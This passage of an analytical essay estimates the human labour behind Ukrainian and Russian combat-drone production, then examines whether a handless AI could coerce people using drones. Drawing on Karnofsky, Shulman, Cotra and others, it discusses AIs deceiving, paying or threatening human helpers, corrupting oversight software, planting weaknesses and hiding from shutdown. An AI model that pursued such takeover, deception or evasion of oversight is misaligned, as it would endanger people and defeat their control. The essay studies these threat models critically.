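drones. If F is $50,000, s is a quarter of an hour and w is $5, N is 40,000. A company that makes 100,000 identical drones a month reaches that number in 12 days, but one that makes 1,000 a week needs 40 weeks.

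These costs are only an illustration, but most Ukrainian makers are closer to the second company. If the more than 160 makers had split 2025's 3 million FPV drones equally, each would have built about 19,000, usually in several models. Designs change within weeks as Russian forces jam new frequencies or pilots ask for a different camera. A supervisor needs only a minute to show an assembler where a wire now goes, but an engineer may have to rebuild the fixture that holds the wire for a robot.

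Small batches cannot be the whole explanation. Carmakers build the same model for years and have far more money, yet people still make most car wiring bundles by hand. Engineers could replace many of a drone's loose wires with rigid plugs or boards that click together. These would be easier for a robot to handle, but they would add weight and cost and tie the company more closely to one design.

Russian attacks are another reason not to build one large automated plant. TAF makes batteries and drones in separate places because of the shelling, although its founder told dev.ua that this makes quality harder to control. In June 2026 the founder of General Cherry, another large FPV maker, announced that a Russian attack had damaged one of its sites but hurt no employees, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian attack damages production facility of Ukraine's FPV giant*. A company that loses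 a few tables and soldering irons can start again in another basement, but recovering from the loss of a room full of robots would be much harder. Splitting up production also creates work, since somebody has to pack the parts and drive them between sites.

### Output and staff at three manufacturers

Vyriy gives the clearest account of how long assembly takes. One person used to spend a whole day on four to six drones, a manager told Volynskyi (2026), in *A drone made every three minutes*. Over an eight-hour day, that is 80 to 120 minutes each. The company then divided the work among nine people in a line. The first assembles the frame, the second mounts the motors, the third does the wiring, and so on, and a finished drone comes off the end every three minutes:

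9 people × 3 minutes = 27 person-minutes per drone.

An inspector checks every drone at the end of the line and returns faulty ones to the assembler. If the inspector is a tenth person, the total is 30 minutes. Either way, each worker's output has roughly tripled or quadrupled without robots.

The line moves only as fast as its slowest worker. If the wiring took four minutes and every other step took three, the line would finish a drone every four minutes and the other eight people would spend a quarter of their time waiting. Vyriy therefore has to divide the job evenly. The same manager told 24 Kanal, a Ukrainian news outlet, that small steps also make new staff productive sooner. The time saved matters to the company's finances too, because under the old system a drone might get two minutes of work and then sit for two hours before the next person worked on it.

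The company presented the 27-minute figure itself at an industry conference. The figure probably describes an assembly line running well, and it leaves out the work of making the parts. Vyriy keeps its total output secret, according to dev.ua's *We need developers so that robots that make decisions to kill Russians*, so there is no way to check the figure against a payroll.

General Cherry makes more than 100,000 drones a month, twice as many as a year earlier. Its co-founder told RBC-Ukraine in *Понад 100 000 на місяць* (in Ukrainian) that staff work without days off, practically around the clock. Assembling 100,000 drones a month at Vyriy's new pace would take 45,000 hours of work, or about 280 people working 160 hours each. At two hours per drone, it would take 1,250 people.

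SkyFall employs about 4,000 people, including former seamstresses and car mechanics, according to tportal's *Ukrajinski Vampir mijenja bojište* (in Croatian). Unlike Vyriy, the company says it has no trouble finding workers. It makes up to 100,000 Vampire bombers a year, as well as Shrike FPV drones and interceptors. If each employee worked 1,800 hours a year and the company made only Vampires, 100,000 of them would take 72 hours of staff time each, counting engineers, managers and everyone else on the payroll. The true figure must be lower because staff also work on the other products.

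The plant near Munich shows the same difference between assembly time and staff time. It employs about 60 people and expects to have 200 by 2027, according to BGR's *This German-Ukrainian Plant Claims It Will Build Over 10,000 Drones A Year*. If 200 people built 10,000 drones a year, each drone would take 36 hours of staff time. The plant's main product, the Linza, is a reusable carrier and bomber that needs more work than an FPV drone. A small plant also spreads the time of its managers, testers and buyers over fewer drones.

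### Why Ukraine builds fewer drones than it could

In January 2026 Ukraine's National Security and Defense Council put the country's capacity at more than 8 million FPV drones a year. Ukraine made 3 million in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Battlefield math is changing in Ukraine*. Part of the gap is because the output figure is for 2025 and the capacity figure is for 2026. OSW (2025), a Polish research centre, had expected Ukraine to make over 2 million FPV drones in 2025, out of more than 4.5 million drones of all types.

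Capacity is what companies could build if they had the orders and the parts. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) reports that the government's plan for the year was 7 million drones of every type, which is below the stated capacity for FPV drones alone. Most independent estimates are lower, at 5 to 6 million aircraft and boats, according to the Kyiv Post.

Ukraine's estimated 450,000 FPV launches in June 2026 are hard to reconcile with the independent estimates of drone production. At that rate the army would use 5.4 million FPV drones in a year, almost as many as the estimated production of all types combined. June may have been unusually busy, Ukraine may be building more drones than outsiders think, or the launch estimate may be too high.

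A shortage of money seems to explain much of the gap between capacity and output. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Ukraine's factories were already producing more drones than the state could afford. A deputy defence minister has since said that the industry could make 20 million a year if allies paid enough. OSW estimated that a front-line brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month in 2025 but needed about 2,500.

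Officials do not always distinguish production capacity from output. TechRadar reports that Ukraine's capacity had reached 10 million drones a year, but quotes Volodymyr Zelensky as saying "We make 10 million". A labour estimate based on his wording would include millions of drones that have not been built.

### Chinese parts and the labour inside them

For much of the war, Ukrainian workshops have assembled drones largely from Chinese parts. In the first half of 2024, the drone maker TAF earned $160 million from making drones and $500 million from importing parts, according to dev.ua's *40,000 per month*.

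Ukrainian companies have since replaced many of these imports. In March 2025, Vyriy delivered 1,000 thermal-imaging FPV drones built entirely from Ukrainian parts, including cameras and other electronics, as Militarnyi's *Ukraine Produces First Thousand Fully Domestic FPV Drones* reports. General Cherry and the Croatian company Orqa plan an underground components plant in Ukraine to phase out Chinese parts, according to Censor.net's *Drone production*. But Ukraine still imports lithium batteries and some microelectronics from China, as Acento's *Ucrania quiere reducir su dependencia de China para fabricar sus drones* (in Spanish) reports.

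A Ukrainian part may also depend on foreign materials. TAF's founder thinks a drone cannot be made entirely in Ukraine because the country lacks carbon and microchips. A flight controller can count as Ukrainian if a Ukrainian machine solders it together, even though its chips come from abroad. People refined the silicon for those chips, ran the chip plant and packed the finished chips. Others mined lithium for the battery and made the magnets for the motors. Machines do much of this work, but people build, supply and repair them.

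The price of a drone gives a rough idea of how much labour lies in the parts. At $5 an hour, 27 minutes of assembly costs $2.25, less than 1 per cent of the price of a $350 drone. Even two hours would cost only $10. If a fifth of the price eventually pays wages somewhere along the supply chain, at an average of $7 an hour, the drone contains

$350 × 0.2 ÷ $7 = 10 hours

of human labour, five to twenty times as much as the final assembly. Nobody has measured either number for an FPV drone, so the ten hours could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Final assembly would still be the smaller part.

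### The Alabuga plant

Russia builds its version of the Shahed at Alabuga, an industrial zone near Yelabuga in Tatarstan, about 1,200 kilometres from Ukraine. The plant assembles around 5,000 a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Fire Point builds 100 attack drones every day, all day*. That would be 60,000 a year, which is consistent with the roughly 55,000 long-range drones Russia launched at Ukraine in 2025. Some of those were decoys, though, and may have been built elsewhere.

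A Shahed weighs about 200 kilograms, has an engine and a large body, and needs more assembly than an FPV drone. Much of the workforce is young. Independent Russian journalists say the plant forces trade-school students to work on the production line and recruits children through science camps (DW, *Child labor used to build Russian drones*, 2025).

The plant also recruits abroad through a programme called Alabuga Start, aimed mainly at women aged 18 to 22. In 2024 the Associated Press reported that about 200 women from African countries were working there. The advertisements promised a free flight, a wage, and work and study in fields such as hospitality. Women told the agency they learned only on arrival that they would be building drones. Some also complained of long hours, constant surveillance, lower pay than they expected, and chemicals that irritated their skin.

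The agency interviewed only some of the women, so their accounts do not establish what every recruit knew. But the advertisements are public, and drone assembly is very different from the hospitality work they offered. Estimating the hours of labor that go into each Shahed would require a reliable count of the assembly workers, which is not available. The plant's efforts to find workers still suggest that it could not easily have replaced them with machines.

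### An automated factory in a shipping container

The most automated drone factory publicly described by autumn 2026 appears to be Russian. In September, Ushkuynik, the company behind the well-known fibre-optic FPV drone Knyaz Vandal Novgorodsky, presented an assembly plant inside a standard 40-foot shipping container. The company told the state news agency RIA Novosti that the plant assembles and tests up to 400 attack drones a day with no people in the production process (*"Ушкуйник" впервые представил комплекс автоматической сборки БПЛА*, 2026, in Russian).

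The container would make one drone every 3.6 minutes, slightly slower than Vyriy's nine assemblers. If Vyriy's line ran day and night, three shifts totalling 27 people would make 480 drones a day, so the container would replace about 22 assemblers. Twenty-one containers could match Ukraine's FPV output for 2025 if they really ran at full speed every day of the year.

No outsider has confirmed the claim, and "up to 400" is a maximum. The company also says that the plant assembles drones from large units and that it adapted the drone's design to the plant. A unit might be an arm with its motor already attached or a body with its electronics already wired. In that case, people or other machines would have done the most awkward work before the parts reached the container. Somebody would still have to deliver and load the units, clear jams, repair the equipment and take away the finished drones.

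American projects have automated other stages. Reim reports in *Startup Develops Factory To Print And Glue Together Thousands Of Drones* that Divergent, a California manufacturer, has 23 robot arms that can assemble structures faster than its printers can make the parts. But these structures are rigid and have none of a drone's loose wires. In a US Army project, 3D printers in a mobile container made an aircraft within 24 hours of its flight, and a team of three then assembled it, according to the U.S. Army's *Motors assembled at Tobyhanna Army Depot power drone to world-record flight*.

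If the Russian plant performs as described, it is good evidence that final assembly does not require a humanlike hand. Its designers seem to have adapted the drone to the machine, much as electronics companies did long ago with circuit boards. The plant would be weaker evidence that a factory can do without people, because it depends on the factories that supply it.

### Assembly hours per year and per casualty

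Ukraine's total assembly time is the number of drones multiplied by the hours each one takes. The low figure is 0.45 hours per drone, from Vyriy's new line. The high figure is 2 hours, from Vyriy's old method, assuming an eight-hour day. Many small workshops probably still work that way. The average of 1 hour is a guess between the two. For the number of drones, the low case uses actual 2025 output, the middle case uses the June 2026 launch rate, and the high case uses stated capacity.

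| FPV drones a year | At 0.45 hours each | At 1 hour each | At 2 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | 1.35 million hours | 3 million hours | 6 million hours |
| 5.4 million | 2.4 million hours | 5.4 million hours | 10.8 million hours |
| 8 million | 3.6 million hours | 8 million hours | 16 million hours |

The table's middle estimate, 5.4 million hours, is the work of 3,000 people at 1,800 hours a year. The lowest and highest estimates are equivalent to 750 and about 8,900 people. Even the highest is much smaller than the 80,000 people in Ukraine's drone programme. SkyFall alone employs more than 3,000 people, so a count of assemblers leaves out most of the people in the industry.

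Ukraine launches about 13 to 19 FPV drones for each Russian they kill or wound, depending on what share of casualties the drones cause. The most favourable case takes 13 drones, all in working order, at Vyriy's pace:

13 × 0.45 ≈ 6 hours per casualty.

In the least favourable case, Ukraine launches 19 drones per casualty, a quarter of those delivered do not work, and each takes 2 hours to build:

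19 ÷ 0.75 × 2 ≈ 51 hours per casualty.

If FPV drones cause three quarters of casualties, a quarter of the drones delivered are faulty and each takes an hour to assemble, the result is about 20 hours. All three figures attribute all the assembly work to casualties, although many of the drones destroy vehicles or equipment instead.

The record of the drone maker General Cherry allows a partial check. Units using its drones hit nearly 40,000 targets in the spring of 2026. If the company delivered 300,000 drones in those three months and units launched them all, they used about 7.5 drones per target, which took 3 to 15 hours in total to assemble. Hours per target should be lower than hours per casualty, since most targets are not people.

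Twenty hours of assembly per casualty is little compared with the other work involved. If the parts and materials in each of the 20 or so drones in the middle case took ten hours of labour, the supply chain adds about 200 hours per casualty. If the 80,000 people in the drone programme each worked 200 hours in June 2026, work in the field came to 16 million hours. That is about 400 hours for each of Russia's 39,300 casualties that month, and more per casualty if drones did not cause them all. A robot that did all the assembly would therefore save only around 3 per cent of the human work behind each casualty.

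## Whether an AI without hands could hold coercive power

An AI without good robotic hands could not take over the work people do to run a drone fleet. It would have to use drones that people had already prepared, or get people to keep preparing them. Several writers on AI risk think it could get people to help by paying, deceiving or threatening them.

### The argument in five premises

Applied to drones, their argument runs like this:

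1. Coercive force needs no dexterity.
2. Software can direct that force.
3. Existing stocks last long enough for the AI's purposes, or people continue to supply the support labour.
4. The AI can pay, mislead or threaten the people who supply that labour.
5. Defenders cannot cut off the supplies or defeat the fleet.

If all five are true, an AI could force people to obey it while its own robots still could not change a battery.

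Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes a broader version of the argument in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He leaves aside why an AI would turn on people and asks whether many AI systems, each about as capable as a person, could overthrow humanity if they tried together. These systems would have no bodies but could do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could also run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population.

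He compares these AIs to a huge number of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down our civilisation using only the internet. Most of us would find that alarming, but those people would still need humans or robots on Earth to do anything physical here.

An argument with five premises can look stronger than it is. If each premise independently had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But the premises are not independent. An AI clever enough to fool its suppliers would probably also be better at outwitting its enemies, so the real chance could be well above a third.

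### Threats without hands

Drones have been good at keeping people off roads and shipping lanes, and much worse at making governments surrender. An AI that needs workers has to make people turn up each morning and solder properly, not just keep them away from a place. A drone outside a workshop can film who comes to work, but it can't check whether the solder joints are sound. The AI could make some people supervise the others, but it would then rely on the supervisors' hands for work the drones can't do.

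In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, described an AI that tells governments not to interfere while it builds robots, and threatens them with a biological weapon that could kill most people. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that governments would rather lose most of their people than lose power for good. Shulman replied that leaders would be choosing between certain death and a promise of good treatment, which might or might not be true.

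The inequality for coercion, (q − r)H > pV, shows what each of them is relying on. Suppose the AI's promises are unreliable, so the harm H is 90 per cent likely if the government refuses (q) and still 80 per cent likely if it complies (r). Suppose also that pV, the value of what the government would give up times its chance of keeping it by refusing, is 6. If H is 10, the left-hand side is 1 and the government should refuse. If H is 100, the left-hand side is 10 and it should comply, even though the AI's promises are no more reliable. Shulman's answer therefore depends on a weapon far deadlier than a fleet of drones.

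Patel objects that V would be enormous too. If compliance meant losing everything to the AI later, V might also be 100. With p at one half, pV would be 50, and the government should again refuse. But a demand not to interfere hides how much is at stake, because leaders only have to hold back, and each month of waiting may seem less harmful than an attack. This is also the kind of demand that drones have enforced best.

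### How software could come to command a fleet

In late 2026, people still choose the targets for most drones. This obstacle for today's software may not last, because finding targets and steering towards them are already remote work. If Karnofsky is right about how many copies of itself an AI could run, it could assign thousands to replace each of Ukraine's combat drone pilots.

An AI without hands would still need a way to control the drones. A large model in a data centre depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam, while a small drone has room for only a modest computer. Shulman told Patel that developers could shrink a model for military equipment by removing most of what it knows about other subjects. Such a model should be able to steer a drone at a truck, but coercion requires more judgement, since the software also has to notice that someone has obeyed and break off the attack.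 A model too small to understand a sign saying "we surrender" could kill people but would be bad at coercing them, because surrendering might not stop the attack.

The AI would also need control of somebody's weapons. In the scenario Shulman discusses at greatest length, governments build largely automated armies because each fears that its rivals will do so first. The AI therefore doesn't have to capture weapons in battle, because people have handed them over. AI systems have already corrupted the software meant to keep them in check, but everything seems to be going well until a government gives its army an order and nothing happens.

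Patel suggested that nobody would be naive enough to give one AI control of every robot. Shulman answered that AI systems would have designed the robots' software and could have left weaknesses in all of it. Patel cited Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, but overstated the example by saying Thompson had given himself access to every Unix machine. In a 1984 lecture, Thompson explained how he had altered a compiler, which turns source code into a working program, so that it secretly added a login for him. Programmers can catch this trick by compiling the same code with a second, independent compiler. The check fails if someone has corrupted both, and Shulman assumes that every AI system people could use for checking is part of the plot.

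Dexterity matters less in this scenario than it might seem, because by then robots do most physical work. Cotra describes a similar world in Planned Obsolescence, her newsletter. Her milestones for AI production, by which she means everything from chip factories to power plants, depend on what would happen if people stopped working:

- At "adequacy", machines could just about keep producing by themselves.
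- At "parity", losing the AIs would slow production more than losing the people.
- At "supremacy", production would speed up if people left.

She expects every country to rely on a fully automated army by the time of supremacy, when AI systems could easily take over. At that stage, an AI's lack of hands would no longer be a problem for it.

Armies in Ukraine gave software control of a drone's final approach to its target long before any machine could repair a broken drone at the front. If automation continues in this order, an army could have weapons that fight without people but still need people to repair them. If those weapons stopped obeying orders, the mechanics might stop work, and the AI would have only the equipment already in stock.

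### How long a stock of drones would last

The simplest estimate divides the stock by monthly use. If S is the number of working drones and u is the number used each month, the stock lasts

T = S ÷ u

months. Drones also deteriorate in storage. Batteries lose capacity, and a radio that worked last year may be useless against this year's jammers. If a fraction d of the remaining stock becomes unusable each month, it lasts

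T = ln(1 + dS/u) ÷ d

months. Suppose an AI controls a million working FPV drones and 3 per cent of the remainder become useless each month. Both numbers are invented, but two of the rates of use below come from the war in Ukraine.

| Rate of use | Drones per month | Months with no deterioration | Months with 3% deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's estimated FPV launches in June 2026 | 451,500 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
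| Attacks around Kherson, at 2,500 a week | 10,800 | 93 | 44 |
| A threat that people mostly obey | 1,000 | 1,000 | 114 |

Deterioration makes little difference in a major war because the drones run out first. If a threat succeeds and the drones are used up more slowly, deterioration becomes the main limit, reducing the time they last from 83 years to less than ten.

A threat uses few drones because it uses none when people comply. The last row assumes 200 demands a month, of which people refuse one in ten, with 50 drones sent after each refusal:

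200 × 0.1 × 50 = 1,000.

If people refused every demand, the rate would rise tenfold to 10,000, about the same as around Kherson. So maintaining a threat takes more drones as people stop believing it or decide to resist. They also have a reason to resist if they know that nobody can replace the drones, because each one used against them weakens the next threat.

The size of the area matters even more. The attacks around Kherson covered about 390 square miles. Ukraine is roughly 600 times as large, so attacks at the same density over the whole country would use about 1.5 million drones a week, and a stock of a million would last less than five days. An AI with a finite stock could threaten a few places or a few people for years, but not everyone at once. Shulman accordingly talks about threats to individual leaders as well as to whole countries.

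A more basic problem with the calculation is that an AI without hands can't use a drone in a crate, because somebody has to charge it, fit the explosive and carry it outside. S should include only drones that people have already armed and put into automatic launchers. The largest attack of that kind so far, Operation Spiderweb, launched 117 drones. An AI with a million drones in crates might have a usable stock of only a few hundred.

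Threats also require surveillance, because the AI has to know who has obeyed. At 48 quadcopter flights a day for each place, watching a hundred places would take 4,800 flights and as many battery changes. At two minutes each, the changes alone would occupy 20 people working eight-hour shifts. Existing street cameras and phones could do some of the watching, but people maintain those networks too.

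Even if repairs and deliveries raised the workforce from twenty people to several times that number, it would be far smaller than the 80,000 in Ukraine's drone programme. A limited threat might therefore need few workers, but it could hardly last a week without them.

### Paying and misleading helpers

The easiest way for an AI without hands to do physical work would be to hire people. Shulman told Patel that an AI could steal cryptocurrency, as North Korea does, and contact people online to carry out physical tasks, some of them under false pretences. Patel doubted that it could set up so many jobs, since a person has to appear at a bank to open an account and payments go through many checks. Shulman conceded that even tens of billions of stolen dollars would not build a national-scale army. He claimed only that the money would make a range of quiet, illegal actions possible.

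In Karnofsky's Cold Takes scenario, the AIs also recruit human allies through deception, blackmail and promises of better treatment once the AIs are in charge. These allies could rent buildings and servers in their own names, so the authorities would see only an ordinary business.

Deceived workers have already helped build and deliver drones. The Russian truck drivers in Spiderweb did not know the real purpose of their cargo, and some of the women recruited to the Alabuga drone plant said they had expected different work. But people set up both deceptions and were there to keep them going. When a driver found the drones, human agents had a story ready for him. An AI could probably tell such a story over the phone, but it could not move the cargo to another truck if the driver ran away.

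Some people have also acted for an AI without being tricked by its owner. Coefficient Giving mentions several who came to believe that an AI system was sentient, became emotionally attached to it and tried to carry out what they took to be its wishes. These cases are evidence that software can lead some people to act, but weak evidence that it could recruit reliable mechanics, since a person in that state of mind may be hard for anyone to direct.

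### People as hands for an AI

In the first part of his interview with Shulman, Patel asked whether existing robots had enough dexterity for all the physical work an AI might want. Shulman agreed that hands were probably the scarcest part of a robot, but he thought people could do the manual work at first. An untrained worker could become "the hands for an AI" by wearing a smartphone on a headset, while the AI watched through the camera and explained each movement.

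Shulman would use these workers to convert car factories to making robots. The car industry makes more than 60 million vehicles a year, and he calculates that the same mass of machinery would be enough for a billion human-sized robots. At 1.5 tonnes a car, each robot would weigh 90 kilograms, which is plausible for that size. But cars have no part comparable to a hand, and hands are difficult to build for reasons other than their mass.

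Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described much the same plan to Rodriguez in September 2025. A company with superintelligent AI would begin by paying millions of people to work in special economic zones. Each worker would be "kind of like a 'moist robot'", he said. Someone who knew nothing about construction could point a phone at the job and hear where each part went.

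How much more could people produce this way? Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), call AI-directed human labour the first of three stages in a rapid growth of industry. Fully automated robot factories come next, followed by nanotechnology. They estimate that the first stage could raise physical output about tenfold:

| Source of the gain | Increase |
|---|---|
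| More productive workers | about 2× |
| Better-run organisations | about 3× |
| More people doing manual work | about 2× |

The product is 12, rounded to about 10. Only the first two rows raise output per worker, together by a factor of 6. If the same gain applied to Ukraine's drone programme, about 13,000 people could do the work of 80,000.

That is still a lot of people, and the estimate is rough because Davidson and Hadshar compare the best workers and firms today with average ones. Top firms may owe part of their lead to better machines or customers, which advice through a headset would not provide. Shulman suggests that physical movements may be about 10 per cent of the work in the economy, but some work involves more. In the Guardian's list of jobs for an American drone patrol, maintenance staff made up 36 per cent. Mechanics spend part of their time looking and thinking, so physical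 handling is less than 36 per cent of the work, but replacing everyone who works at a desk would still leave a large ground crew.

Coaching should work best for simple assembly, since Vyriy already teaches beginners to build an FPV drone in 20 hours. Repair would be harder because the AI could not feel whether a connector was loose, although it could ask the worker to wiggle the connector and say what happened.

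### A thousand workers or tens of millions

In a debate with Lee about self-sufficient AI, Cotra asked whether an AI population could survive on the work of a thousand unskilled people who wore cameras on their heads and took instructions through earpieces. Lee said that an AI might be able to run a society like this a decade or more before robots could do everything. He thought it would take tens of millions of people, though, and he hoped they wouldn't put up with it.

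Lee's number depends more on where the work is than on any one task. Robots might do 99 per cent of the work in a mine, but if the mine is in Chile, the person who does the remaining 1 per cent has to be in Chile. Other people have to climb telephone poles or crawl under buildings to connect cables. A modern economy has so many of these jobs, in so many places, that a thousand people gathered in one town could not do them. Lee later said he did not know whether the total was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

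Cotra was imagining a later stage, in which millions of robots do most of the work and people only fill the gaps. Her guess for how many people an AI would need at present is the same as Lee's first guess, tens of millions. They disagree about how far and how fast that number could fall. She thinks the number matters a great deal for any attempt at takeover, because an AI that needed only hundreds or thousands of people could rely on coerced people or willing defectors.

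Lee added that the right people might be hard to replace even with an AI coach. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Much of what those workers know, such as the settings that stop one machine from causing a particular fault, is not written down. Cotra answered that companies would already have trained AI systems on this work because it is so profitable. If they had not, a very capable AI could relearn it by trial and error.

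Both numbers refer to keeping the AI systems running, along with their chips and power stations. A drone fleet needs far fewer people, but an AI that commands one needs both the fleet and its own infrastructure. A stockpile of drones that lasted four years would be of little use to it if its data centre lost electricity in the first month.

An AI could have tens of millions of helpers without a vast conspiracy, because most of them would not have to know that they were helping. A miner in Chile already works for wages without asking whose chips the copper ends up in. An AI that stayed hidden could benefit from the whole economy's work while deceiving only the few people who might notice something wrong.

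An AI that relies on people who don't know they are working for it would find it hard to coerce anyone while staying hidden, because people have to know about a threat before they can obey it. Once the AI made its demands in public, the miners, power engineers and truck drivers it relied on would learn whom they were working for, and some would stop. The AI would then have to threaten many people it had not needed to threaten before.

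### Forced labour at Mittelwerk

Nazi Germany forced prisoners to do difficult technical work for a war most of them wanted it to lose. From late 1943 the Mittelwerk company built V-2 rockets, the first long-range ballistic missiles, in tunnels under a hill near Nordhausen. Most of its workers were prisoners from the Dora concentration camp, who enlarged the tunnels and then helped assemble the rockets. Each rocket had thousands of parts and needed careful welding and wiring. The factory built between 5,000 and 6,000 V-2s before the spring of 1945.

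This case partly supports the idea that an AI without hands could hold coercive power, since threats made prisoners build complicated weapons for an enemy. But the threats were only part of the system. SS guards stood over the prisoners, beat them and searched them, German engineers and foremen organised the work, and informers reported on conversations. Other people had to bring food and take away the dead. Nearly all of these jobs needed a human body, and the people who did them had their own reasons to serve the regime, including pay, belief and fear of being sent to the front.

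About 60,000 prisoners passed through Dora and its subcamps, and about 20,000 died. Many of the dead had never worked on rockets. Digging and construction were especially deadly, and in the first winter thousands of men had to sleep in the dusty, unheated tunnels. The SS could let so many die because it could send for more prisoners from other camps. An AI with a small trained workforce could not sustain such losses. If it began with 1,000 technicians and lost a third of them every year and a half, it would have about 300 left after four and a half years.

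Prisoners also sabotaged the rockets. Survivors described bad welds, loose screws and men who urinated on electrical parts. The SS hanged about 200 prisoners for alleged sabotage, some from a crane in the tunnels where the others had to watch. Many V-2s did fail, but engineers had rushed the design into production, and nobody can say how many failures the prisoners caused. The Germans had to inspect rockets built by people who wanted them to fail, without knowing which faults were deliberate.

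An AI might be a better inspector than the foremen at Mittelwerk. The camera that showed a worker's hands to an AI coach would also show a badly soldered joint, and the AI would not get tired. Some sabotage would be harder to see, such as a joint that looked sound but would crack in flight. After catching a saboteur, the AI would still need a person or an armed machine inside the building to punish him. It might threaten him with a drone waiting outside, but the threat would work only if he eventually had to come out, and carrying it out would lose the AI a technician.

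The factory never had to run without the state's protection. Fear kept the prisoners working, but it could not stop an invading army. By the time American troops reached Nordhausen in April 1945, the SS had already marched or transported most of the prisoners away, many of them to their deaths.

### Whether defenders could stop it

The obvious defence is to switch off the computers. Karnofsky accepts in Cold Takes that this would hinder hostile AIs, but thinks they could get round it. Human allies could give them a safe "headquarters" on private property, or the AIs could stay on a company's own servers and appear to be working normally. Once the headquarters had enough weapons and human allies, he thinks governments might hesitate to attack it, as they now hesitate to attack many small countries.

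Shulman told Patel that AIs would be most vulnerable at the beginning, when they depended on a few huge and easily identified server farms, so he would expect a takeover to start in secret. But an AI that had to coerce its first workers with open threats would reveal itself when it was most vulnerable.

If defenders could stop the drones, they would not have to find the computers. Jamming, nets and interceptors already stop large numbers of drones, and overcoming new jamming often requires new parts that somebody has to fit. If defenders could separate an AI from its mechanics, its fleet would become outdated while the defenders' equipment improved. They could also cut off imported batteries and cable, which even governments at war depend on.

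If many companies and governments have capable AIs, the loyal ones could also help stop the rest. Karnofsky replies that this works only if the AIs don't side with each other against people, and he assumes that they do side with each other. With AIs on both sides, however, the defenders would have at least some of the attackers' planning ability, as well as billions of human hands.

Hostile AIs would also find it hard to prepare. Shulman points out that people would be constantly testing and correcting them. They would have to give their human examiners convincing plans for suppressing a robot rebellion while secretly planning one. He thinks this would put them in a much harder position than any human conspirators in history. He still put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or five.

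Patel also asked about the Taliban and the Viet Cong, who outlasted the United States despite having far worse weapons. Shulman answered that American forces could destroy any fixed position but couldn't suppress an insurgency within the legal and ethical limits they accepted. An AI might not accept such limits. He said it could listen through billions of phones and use satellites and other sensors to find people who didn't carry one.

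The fighting in Ukraine gives some reason to doubt that an AI could use drones and phones to find people who hide. Small groups of infantry still cross closely watched ground and hide in cellars and forests. But crossing a kill zone in one night is different from living under surveillance for years, when a person has to buy food and talk to friends. Phones would also be useful to the AI only while somebody kept the networks running.

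People might not unite to defend themselves, either. Shulman compares AIs with the Spanish conquistadors in Mexico, a small force that overthrew the Aztec empire. Local peoples who resented Aztec rule supplied most of the soldiers who took the capital. Similarly, an AI might offer technology to a country that had fallen behind in return for land, workers and protection. Patel doubts that any government would be stupid enough to accept, but the peoples who allied with the Spanish were not stupid, and they also ended up under Spanish rule. Alliances alone do not explain the conquest, since smallpox had killed a large share of the Aztecs by the time the city fell.

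### Coercing people and surviving without them

Michael Vermeer, a RAND scientist who led a study of whether AI could cause human extinction, lists four requirements for it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The AI would have to aim to kill everyone, control the physical systems that could do it, and be persuasive enough to get human help and hide what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating without people, because killing everyone would take further work after society had collapsed.

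An AI that only wanted obedience could do without that last ability. It would need people alive and able to work, and every person it killed would leave it with fewer workers. Coefficient Giving makes the same point about takeover, that an AI which harms the people who maintain it undermines its own survival. But an AI can depend on people in general without depending on any particular person. Cotra writes that AI systems could plausibly keep firm control of the world while people still did key physical tasks for them. Slave owners controlled enslaved people while depending on them for their living.

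The workers' power would depend on how many of them the AI could spare. Suppose it has 1,200 technicians and needs 1,000. It could kill up to 200 and keep operating. If 300 refused to work, it could not kill them all without crippling itself, and they might know that. But each would also know that he could be among the first 200 killed. To succeed, the 300 would have to trust each other and agree on a plan, which would be difficult while the AI watched each of them through a head-mounted camera and spoke to them through an earpiece.

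Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI would not need to hurry. Once people had lost control they would probably never regain it, so the AI would have billions of years to do as it liked. This is a fair reply to Vermeer if the loss of control is permanent. But while the AI depended on people, it would have to keep them working without a long interruption, possibly for a very long time. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10 per cent within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

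Better robots could shorten this period even if their hands stayed poor. Lee told Cotra that cheap, reliable humanoid robots with bad hands could probably do most tasks if people redesigned machines for them, perhaps with bigger knobs. Those people would make themselves easier to replace. Shulman expects human hands to be valuable only until the number of robots approaches the number of people.

People should find the AI's promises hard to believe. It could honestly offer good treatment in return for help building robots, but it would need its helpers least when the time came to keep its word. Workers who expected this would do better to refuse early, while the AI still relied on them. Shulman and Karnofsky both think promises could still win people over, and many people have accepted worse bargains because the alternative was immediate.

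### A small group whose force has no soldiers

A few people who controlled an automated force would face different obstacles from an AI without hands. They have hands, can sign contracts and may already hold public office. They would not need to deceive a whole economy if they could seize a government that people were used to obeying. Groups like this have often failed because they needed soldiers, who can refuse orders.

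Refusing orders can defeat a ruler or a coup, but only if enough people in the right places refuse at about the same time. In Petrograd in 1917, troops fired on demonstrators one day and mutinied the next, and the tsar abdicated within the week. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out against a coup, which collapsed soon afterwards. But when General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing in 1989, the Chinese government found other commanders and went ahead.

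Software that carries out every order would remove this check at the point of attack. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that "whoever controls all the AIs does not need humans". He fears that a few AI systems, and perhaps a few people who chose the systems' values, could end up deciding almost everything.

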